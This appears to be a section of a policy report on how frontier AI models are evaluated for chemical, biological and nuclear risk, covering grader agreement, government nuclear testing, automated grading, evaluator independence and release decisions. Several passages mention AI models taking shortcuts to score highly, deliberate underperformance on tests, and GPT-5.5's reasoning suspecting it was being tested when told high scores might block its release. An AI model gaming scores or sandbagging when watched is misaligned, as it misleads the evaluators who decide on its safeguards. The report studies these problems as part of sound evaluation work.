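If two experts give the same answer very different scores, the difference between two models may be nothing more than a difference between graders. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because graders who pass nearly everything will agree by chance. Researchers often use kappa instead:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between graders, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders each pass 90% of answers, they would agree 82% of the time even if they marked at random at that rate, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. For scores on a scale, researchers may use the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from the answers rather than from the graders.

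Few published CBRN evaluations include such figures. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three specialists grade chemical and biological conversations with models, and the specialists agreed closely on how well a model resisted misuse and how usable its harmful answers were. In ordinary biology, *From Intention To Implementation* (2024) had three experts grade 18 experimental protocols written by an AI system. In cybersecurity, *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) had two experts grade 192 answers about attacks on websites.

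| Graded material | Experts | Strongest agreement | Weakest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological conversations | 3 | resistance to misuse, 0.91 | usability of harmful answers, 0.85 |
| AI-written biology protocols | 3 | correctness of steps, 0.85 | structure, 0.61 |
| Answers about web attacks | 2 | the attacker's intent, 0.80 | completeness of reasoning, 0.24 |

The studies used different statistics, so the figures are better compared within a row than between rows. Experts agreed most on whether something was correct and much less on whether it was complete or well organised. The figure of 0.24 understates how closely the two cybersecurity experts agreed on completeness. They gave identical scores only 52% of the time, but their scores were within one point of each other on nearly every answer.

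Completeness is hard to grade because it depends on what the reader already knows. Gupta and colleagues sensibly told their experts not to mark down a brief plan if they felt fairly sure its author could have supplied the detail with more time, but to mark it down if a crucial step was missing. These instructions are demanding because two careful graders can easily disagree about whether a plan is merely brief or lacks a crucial step.

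At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan in that trial. The technical experts mostly had advanced scientific training, while the operational experts had studied terrorism or organised crime, or had long careers in military, intelligence or police work. Another expert joined when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or when two probability estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues publish no agreement statistic. Even reporting how often the additional expert was needed would have helped.

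The two professions' published averages differ widely for biological plans made with the model. Technical experts gave successful delivery an average chance of 7%, and operational experts gave it 25%. For mass casualties, the averages were 2.6% and about 20%, on either side of the 4% level that the researchers had drawn from past cases. They used the lower average for each decision, which in both cases was the technical experts'. In the radiological domain, the two groups' estimates of delivery were almost the same, at 23% and 25%.

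One likely explanation is that operational experts can't see the scientific mistakes in a biological plan. If so, using the lower figure was right, and a panel of only security specialists would have overstated the danger. Averaging the two groups' scores would have hidden their disagreement, because an average of 5 out of 10 can mean that everyone thinks a plan is mediocre, or that half the graders think it would work and half have noticed why it wouldn't.

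Adding graders does reduce random differences. If r is the intraclass correlation for a single grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between individual graders' scores is 0.4, the average score has a reliability of 0.57 with two graders and 0.73 with four. But adding graders can't correct an error that they all share. Experts with similar training may agree closely and still be wrong, as the virologists were about novices.

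### Knowledge that only governments hold

For most biological questions, a company can hire a university scientist. But US law restricts information about nuclear weapon design, even when someone works it out without seeing a secret document. An evaluator without a security clearance therefore can't write a realistic question, doesn't know the right answer and might not recognise it if the model gave it. Some chemical testing is difficult for a similar reason. An international treaty bans chemical weapons and tightly limits work with the most dangerous substances, so people with relevant practical experience are likely to work in government defence laboratories, and part of what they know is classified.

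The nuclear part of Gupta and colleagues' trial is an example of what private evaluators can do within these limits. It covered acquiring and smuggling nuclear material but not weapon design. A person could qualify as a technical expert through decades of work at nuclear reactors, which is relevant to handling the material but is a different subject from weapons. The finding of no material uplift therefore applies only to acquiring and smuggling nuclear material.

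The best-documented government work comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. It began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

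After a year of these tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations into these two groups. NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, so they checked the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. Anthropic wrote the prompts with the help of examples from NNSA, and NNSA then confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels.

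The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags. Anthropic did find false alarms after it began using the classifier, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. Reviewing several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as discussions of the news.

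These figures describe a safeguard. NNSA's findings about how much Claude could help someone build a weapon are not public, so outsiders can't use this work to judge nuclear uplift. The AI Now Institute reports that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The objection is reasonable for classified facts that appear nowhere in public. It is weaker if a model can piece together something sensitive from open sources, and only people who know the secrets can check whether it has. It also doesn't apply to help with smuggling, which may require no secrets.

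Much less is public about NNSA's work with other developers. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Los Alamos, one of NNSA's laboratories, ran the small laboratory pilot with OpenAI's o1, but that study was about biology.

The current state of the work with Anthropic is unclear. In February 2026, during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Secretary designated the company a "supply chain risk". Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Department of Energy said it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. The order also affected laboratories that used Claude for other work. Axios' *These federal agencies may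 have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists Lawrence Livermore, another NNSA laboratory, where Claude was available to nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers.

Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. A month later, Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the company had lost a legal challenge to it. Anthropic lists the classifier among "past projects" in its account of its partnership with the Energy Department, which may mean only that the classifier has been built. It is not publicly known whether NNSA still tests new Claude models. A company that loses access to NNSA can't hire a replacement, so nuclear testing can stop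 for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Replacing expert time with automated tests

Experts' time is expensive, and developers now release models so often that the same few people would have to grade answers almost continuously. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1 wanted more experts. They also wanted new automated tests, because expert studies may become impractical as models improve faster. The usual compromise is to have experts write a rubric once and a language model apply it. The UK's AI Security Institute does this for long written tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

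The RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of building an automated grader, using four sets of answers that experts had already graded, two of them from biology. Giving the model a single rubric worked better than more elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into many small criteria. In several cases the best grader was as accurate as people without expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost. However, the comparison with people came from a small pilot, and matching non-experts is a low standard in a subject where non-experts miss the important mistakes. Dev and colleagues advise checking an automated grader against specialists before using it. An earlier RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also called for more rigorous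 work on accuracy and noted that rubrics do not capture the order of steps well.

Automated graders seem better at ranking models than at giving them accurate absolute scores. In Jin and colleagues' study, the AI grader put conversations in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance to misuse and 0.63 for the usability of harmful answers. But on a 100-point scale, it scored 23.8 points higher than the experts on resistance, which makes a model look safer than experts think it is, and 18.4 points higher on usability, which makes it look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader only to compare models. Capability thresholds require absolute scores, so a developer that set a threshold using experts' grades and then switched to an AI grader could easily misjudge whether a model had reached it.

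Experts can correct a consistent error of this kind by regrading a sample. If the gap between the two sets of scores has a standard deviation of 15 points, regrading 100 answers gives the average gap to within about 3 points. At 15 minutes an answer, that takes 25 hours, whereas regrading a full set of 1,000 would take 250. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which an AI system grades first and experts check its scores. Subtracting the average gap doesn't correct the order of wrongly ranked answers. Experts also have to regrade a new sample for each new model, because a grader that was accurate on one model's style of writing may not be accurate on another's.

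Automated grading may lose very little where experts disagree among themselves. In the cybersecurity study, the AI grader's agreement with the experts' average on completeness was 0.27, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other. Its agreement on the attacker's intent was 0.35, far below the experts' 0.80. Experts are therefore hardest to replace where there is a definite right answer that takes expertise to recognise.

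The greater loss would be in questioning models by hand. A rubric contains only what its writers thought of in advance, so an automated test can't give credit for a dangerous idea they missed, and it can detect useful help within a refusal only if someone has set it up to check for that. SecureBio's specialists noticed such help in conversation. A developer with limited expert time would do better to automate most of the grading and keep its specialists for choosing obstacles and probing the model.

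NNSA's list of warning signs shows how much experts can contribute without being present. People without clearance used it to build a working tool, but they can't tell what NNSA had to leave out. If a model revealed something missing from the list, neither they nor an automated test built from it would detect the problem.

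## Securing independent evaluation

A developer that tests its own model also bears the consequences of a bad result, such as stronger safeguards, a delayed release or lost sales. NTIA, a US government agency, found that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than outside ones but unlikely to be sufficient, partly because people may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves. Outside evaluators can correct for this only if they are independent of the developer, and they may be independent in one respect but not another.

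| What a developer may control | How this can bias the result |
|---|---|
| Payment | An evaluator who wants more work may soften its conclusions |
| Methods | The tests may miss whatever the developer also overlooked |
| Access | Refusals may hide ability and lower the scores |
| Time | The evaluator can't repair faulty tests or follow up odd results |
| Publication | Readers may see mostly the favourable assessments |
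| Cuts to the text | A report may keep its reassuring results and lose the worrying ones |

Most of these problems lead evaluators to underestimate risk, but some can lead them to overestimate it. A rushed evaluator may not notice that a model got a high score by taking a shortcut, and an evaluator whose donors worry about AI has some reason to report danger.

### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's rules

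AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing.

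SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and explains how it applies the standard under five headings: access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information. In its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio also checks its assessment against AEF-1. This check is useful, but SecureBio is judging its own compliance with rules it helped to write.

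SecureBio asks for model versions without safeguards. It also discloses which version it used in each test and explains how any lack of access probably affected its judgement of the risk, so that readers can tell a low score from an inconclusive one.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and works for others without payment, and every public report discloses which arrangement applied. It accepts no funding that depends on the results and gives no developer control over its work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on what they find. Some assessors decline it.

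Evaluators still face pressure to keep a client under these rules. If an evaluator expects five more contracts from a developer, and a harsh report would make each one 20% less likely, the evaluator would lose one contract on average. An unpaid evaluator can lose future access in the same way.

A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would organise at first. Evaluators would then depend less on any single company. But the Forum is the companies' own body, so evaluators' independence would depend largely on who chose the recipients. Philanthropy is the main alternative, but the sums are modest. The Decoder reports that AVERI, an auditing institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies, which is enough for about four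 laboratory trials like Active Site's.

SecureBio also chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the full ability of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio decided how to test them. This advice helps because the developer knows the model best, and an evaluator who ignores it may score the model too low. The evaluator still has to look for approaches that the developer hasn't thought of.

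### Keeping the questions private

A developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it, deliberately or by accident. SecureBio therefore forbids developers from training on its evaluations, withholds the answers to its private tests, and reports only overall scores so that developers can't target particular questions. It also adds canary strings, unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find.

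SecureBio keeps some questions entirely in-house and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the questions it shares. A model that had trained on the shared questions would probably do better on those. This check can detect only large differences. If a model's true success rate were 60% on both 200 shared questions and 100 private ones, the difference between its two scores would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is more than the nine-point improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Biology.

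Secrecy also makes problems harder to fix. OpenAI couldn't have fixed GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals from an average score alone, so SecureBio had to tell the company about the behaviour.

### Who may publish and who may cut

An evaluator with full access and its own methods can still lose control over what the public learns. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The excerpts allow assessors to use their work for research and publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing approval.

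The definition of confidential information includes the output of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and any work the assessor did using that version. OpenAI doesn't release refusal-free variants, so results from them would stay confidential unless OpenAI agreed to their disclosure, although these results are the most direct evidence about a capability threshold. SecureBio has published such results for three OpenAI models, so OpenAI either gave permission or offered SecureBio different terms.

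A right of approval can distort the public record even if nobody edits the reports. Suppose four out of ten assessments find a serious problem. If all six favourable reports are published but only two of the four unfavourable ones, 25% of the published reports will show a serious problem, compared with 40% of all assessments.

SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication and flag confidential business information, but does not let them remove anything to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so nobody has to rely on the company's summary. These policies are hard to reconcile with a contract that requires the company's approval. The conflict would become serious if OpenAI objected to a finding that was neither confidential nor inaccurate.

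Evaluators have good reasons to cut some material themselves. SecureBio withholds hazardous information and states whether the cuts affect its conclusions. It identifies this information using BioTIER's list of prompts that models should refuse, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute also recommends this kind of "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details such as CBRN datasets.

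Readers can more easily trust the redactions in a developer's report if an outsider has seen the removed text. In a 2025 pilot of its risk reports, Anthropic redacted passages that could help with misuse or that were commercially sensitive. It showed all the redacted text to METR, an outside evaluator, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Other developers could easily copy this procedure, which works even for findings that nobody should publish.

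### Guidance from the industry

The Frontier Model Forum describes three purposes for outside assessments. Assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can also test the model with their own methods, and supply expertise or staff the developer lacks.

Assessors have the most freedom when they use their own methods. If they repeat the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, they may find mistakes in how the developer ran them, but they will also reproduce any design flaws. A review of the methods can find those flaws but can't show whether the developer ran the tests correctly. The Forum says assessors usually repeat only results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold, which is a sensible use of limited time.

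The Forum's account leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold. But developers usually judge that distance from their own tests. If those tests underestimate the model's ability, the developer will arrange less of the outside scrutiny that might have revealed the error.

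OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, is mainly about making a test valid. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's greatest ability, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models, because each purpose needs a different set-up. A comparison should use the same scaffolds for every model, while a test of ability should use the strongest realistic scaffold for the model in question. Reports should also disclose the computing budget and how the evaluators checked for five faults:

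- shortcuts that earn marks without the intended ability
- refusals
- answers that the model had already seen or could look up
- broken questions
- deliberate underperformance

OpenAI gives examples of evaluations that overestimated and underestimated what models can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes that came from shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute improved performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 59% by raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, and performance was still increasing at the larger budget.

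This advice would improve most evaluations, but the playbook doesn't cover payment or the right to publish, so an evaluator who followed all of it could still be unable to release an unwelcome result. SecureBio's rules on independence don't prevent an evaluator from using a scaffold too weak to show what the model can do.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own agent scaffold. This is a reasonable minimum because many customers use Codex. Evaluators should also try other scaffolds, since GPT-5.6 Sol did better under a different one in Wang and colleagues' biological tasks.

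### How long evaluators get

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, a period with six weekdays, including Good Friday. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) two weeks later. During its access, SecureBio ran automated tests and had specialists converse with the model. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the model's refusals, so it was unsure how well they would hold.

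The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted longer. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, after 15 weekdays, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The interim report mattered at least as much as the extra time. It gave OpenAI a week to change the model and SecureBio another week to test the change. If SecureBio had not reported until Friday 13 November, OpenAI would have had one full working day to respond before the release date.

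Some evaluators get even less time than SecureBio had with GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for each model, fix faulty ones and rerun any that give surprising results. Neither of SecureBio's assessments lasted more than 20 working days, the longest period that Charnock and colleagues consider.

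### Access levels and the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a guide to complying with the EU AI Act. According to Fortune (2026), the Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures, but the Code says developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must give outside evaluators free access for testing. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that a developer's report on its model should document external evaluations. Developers that sign the Code must keep records of their safety work for at least ten years.

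The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time but doesn't specify what these mean in practice. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) that they believe match these terms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Term in the Code | When it might be suitable |
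|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

With black-box access, evaluators can prompt the model and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model. Evaluators can also receive information about the training data, the developer's own test results and the safeguards.

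Grey-box access can make some tests much more precise because it may include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of never seeing that answer, whereas log-probabilities would reveal it on the first attempt. The advantage is smaller if the model reasons at length before answering, because its reasoning may differ each time.

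Seeing a model's reasoning can also change how evaluators interpret a result. In a test that OpenAI describes, Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but its reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test of its behaviour in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. Apollo would have had less reason for caution if it had seen only the answers.

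The levels are less helpful for describing biological tests. Charnock and colleagues count a refusal-free variant as black-box access because evaluators still see only what the model writes, so evaluators who face constant refusals fall in the same broad category as those who face none. For a test of dangerous knowledge, removing the refusals probably matters more than seeing inside the model. The best reason to give evaluators white-box access in biology is to let them fine-tune the model, especially before a developer releases weights that anyone could retrain.

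It is also unclear which level of access the Code requires. The Future Society, a non-profit, points out that the Code expressly requires model evaluations to be state of the art. If Charnock and colleagues are right that the state of the art means grey-box access, a company that offers only black-box access may struggle to show that its outside evaluations qualify. The company could argue that the Code accepts best practice as "appropriate" access. Regulators could settle the question by giving examples of appropriate access for particular risks.

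### Reviewing a developer's private evidence

An outside organisation can also review the evidence behind a developer's conclusion instead of testing the model, which is particularly useful when the conclusion depends on expert judgement. An evaluator could not repeat months of specialists' work in a week, but could read their notes, check whether they agreed with each other and ask why the developer dismissed a worrying result.

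The outside reviewers of Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 cite SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of this approach. They want, as a minimum for major releases, a third party to see all the non-public data behind the judgement, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for some other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological risks. The reviewers found this highly concerning, even though they agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Their concern is reasonable, because Anthropic's case relied heavily on a few experts whose work the public can't see.

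METR's reviews of other risks show in more detail how the method works. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report and a draft of its internal review, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview important employees.

METR then reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim could still be true. METR (2026) later published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, along with the original review and an account of the differences.

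Reviewers can't easily find problems that the developer failed to look for. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents describe how a system is supposed to work, which may differ from how it actually works. For example, Anthropic's biological filters weren't running on its feedback platforms, but a reviewer reading about the filters would have had little reason to suspect this.

Testing the model has the opposite weakness, since an evaluator sees real behaviour but only within the versions and time it is given. The two methods work best together, though sometimes only a review is practical. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its worst-case fine-tuning because few organisations could have repeated it. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the final training process. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the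 others.

Independent reviews depend largely on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, is a partial exception. The Next Web reported in August that the trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not yet done so.

### Government testing bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models for biological risks. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, early access to o3 for cybersecurity and biological tests. The British institute's tests of o3 included cybersecurity and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the two bodies' work on frontier capabilities and biological-misuse safeguards has led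 to concrete improvements in the company's systems.

Both bodies began by making voluntary agreements with developers and had no legal power to demand access to a model. OpenAI still calls its work with them "testing partnerships", and Harvard's Belfer Center describes safeguards for frontier models in the United States as mostly voluntary. A developer that can refuse access can also set the terms of access, which may help explain why the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

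Government testers have an advantage over private ones because they don't need a developer's fees and may be able to draw on classified knowledge, which nuclear testing requires. But their work depends on governments' priorities, which can change. In 2024 ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, formed a network of AI safety institutes. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) and focused it on the science of evaluation. Its July guidance for outside evaluators covers automated tests but not tests of agents or safeguards, so it would have been little help with the most important finding about GPT-6.2 Astra.

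Developers also partly determine what the public learns from government tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The British institute publishes some of its own work, including two cybersecurity evaluations cited in the playbook, one of them on GPT-5.5. Publishing chemical and biological results is harder because the details may be hazardous. A government body could still state which model version it tested, for how long and whether it agreed with the developer's conclusion.

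### The case against wide access

Anyone with access to a refusal-free model could leak or misuse it. Charnock and colleagues accept that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to plan an attack, and that details of filters could help someone get past them. These concerns are realistic, as the contractors who obtained an API key through Anthropic's feedback platforms showed. But about 50,000 people had access to those platforms, whereas SecureBio's manual assessment of GPT-5.5 needed three specialists. Developers can vet and monitor such a small group much more closely.

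Deeper access also puts trade secrets at risk. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to infer details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator that works for several companies may carry knowledge between them. Other industries handle similar risks with accounts that expire, records of who opened which file, and rooms where reviewers read documents on site. Developers can also let evaluators examine or fine-tune a model through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. Some more advanced protections are still too slow or awkward for routine use.

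Confidentiality agreements are another common protection, but a broad one can let a developer suppress findings. A better agreement would list the secrets it protects and state that results are not among them.

Outside assessments also take staff time, and the developer may have few people who know how to arrange secure access. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each assessment and using standard terms so that the parties don't negotiate from scratch. Standard terms should help, but they won't increase the number of qualified evaluators, which the Frontier Model Forum says is still small.

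Delay is the hardest objection to answer because its cost varies by release. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and two more weeks of testing would cut the chance of missing it from 20% to 10%. The extra testing would prevent a mistaken release in 0.5% of cases. If such a mistake had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, the testing would prevent about $10 million in expected damage. That might not justify delaying a popular product, but the figure would rise to $100 million if the chance of that damage were 10%.

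These numbers are guesses, but they support giving evaluators more time with models that are much more capable than their predecessors, as Charnock and colleagues' levels do. Developers can avoid some of the delay by starting outside tests on an earlier checkpoint and using the last weeks to check what has changed. More access can also make a model look less dangerous, because evaluators who can rerun a test and read the model's reasoning are more likely to discover that an alarming score was a mistake.

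## Deciding from the results and publishing them

At the end of testing, a developer has scores from automated tests, expert opinions and perhaps the results of a trial with human participants. These often conflict, and the planned release may be only days away. A decision rule therefore has to cover inconclusive evidence, which is what developers usually have for their strongest models.

### Ruling out a threshold

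A developer can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold only by showing that the model would stay below it even after allowing for weaknesses in the testing. A lack of proof that the model crossed the threshold is not necessarily enough, because the test may have been too small or the evaluators may have brought out too little of the model's ability.

If the developer has set a level T for a test in advance, the rule could be

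S + u + e + g < T

where S is the model's score, u is the statistical uncertainty, e is an allowance for weak elicitation and g is an allowance for better tools and methods that appear before the next assessment. Suppose T is 80%, and u, e and g are 5, 8 and 5 percentage points. The developer can then rule out the danger only if the model scores below 62%. To show that the model is above the level, it needs a score of more than 85%, since luck could have raised the score by 5 points. A score between 62% and 85% shows neither.

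Whether a model in that gap gets safeguards depends on the burden of proof. A developer that applies safeguards only after proof of danger would release a model that scores 75% with no safeguards, while one that applies them unless it has ruled out the danger would safeguard the same model. The second rule is better when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. It will also put safeguards on some models that don't need them, because the developer adds the allowances in full, as if everything would go wrong at once.

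The allowances are hard to set. OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals for ChatGPT agent, a product released in July 2025, can be too narrow for small tests. The intervals account for variation in the model's answers to the same questions, but not for the choice of questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 12 of 20 questions right and the other eight wrong. It scores 60% on every run, so the score appears to have no error. But if the 20 questions are a sample of those an attacker might ask, the margin of error is about 21 points.

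An allowance of 8 points for elicitation is not too large either, since changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5.5's score by that much on one set of biological tasks. The allowance for future improvements can be small if the developer will soon retest the model and can still change its safeguards, but it has to be much larger for a model with open weights.

A level can also stop being useful once models exceed it. For the VCT, Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. A score below that would be reassuring, but Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis since February 2026 on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is understandable when strong models pass most of the tests, but it makes it harder to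 say beforehand which result would change the decision.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models needed them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, the model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it could help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude had gone from below the expert baseline on the VCT to comfortably above it. After that result and the planning trial, it was no longer possible to argue that the model knew too little to help a novice, though neither showed that a novice could build a weapon.

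OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July. It had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Browsing may have inflated some of the test scores, and weak elicitation may have lowered others.

Both decisions were reasonable, and easier to make because the companies could still release their products. Anthropic's new filters blocked only a narrow class of information. Taking the same precaution at OpenAI's Critical level would be far more disruptive, because it could halt development. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to wait for proof, although the possible harm is also greater.

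A classification that began as a precaution is now normal for leading models. OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 and all three GPT-5.6 models as High. Anthropic has "conservatively treated" the models before Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 ability.

Anthropic's system card is inconsistent about whether Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. The summary states that it does, but the detailed section calls this difficult to say with full confidence and describes the test results as support for the view that the model "may" cross the threshold. This makes little difference to users because Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway. Anthropic also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the corresponding safeguards are already in place. This saves effort, but it leaves the company less sure of how much harm could follow if those safeguards failed.

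### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The harder question about the model was whether it had reached CB-2, meaning it could replace the world-leading specialist a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic ran the automated CB-2 tests on the model's final version, but generally gave its experts an earlier snapshot that was meant not to refuse requests and had web search and research tools. This snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous tasks.

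Anthropic had defined which levels on the automated tests it considered notable. The first three rows of the table concern known weapons, and the last two concern abilities needed to develop a novel one.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long written virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Screening of DNA orders | all criteria met for 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
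| Modelling and designing biological sequences | 75th percentile of 57 people | exceeded |
| Predicting how a harmless virus's shell assembles | score of a specialised protein model | exceeded |

The one low score provides little reassurance, because Anthropic doubts that the screening test shows whether a design would work and plans to retire the test. On the sequence task, the model predicted better than 90% of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. It might have done better still with a larger token budget.

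Anthropic describes the abilities measured by the last two tests as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences. Low scores could have helped rule out CB-2, but high scores can't show that a model has reached it. Mythos 5.1 passed both tests, so the case for ruling out CB-2 had to rest on evidence from people.

Experts in biological and chemical defence worked with the model on attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, for being comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it a 0. Their average is 2, a score none of them gave. With so few people, nobody can tell whether the chemist who gave a 0 was too harsh or had noticed something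 the others missed. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

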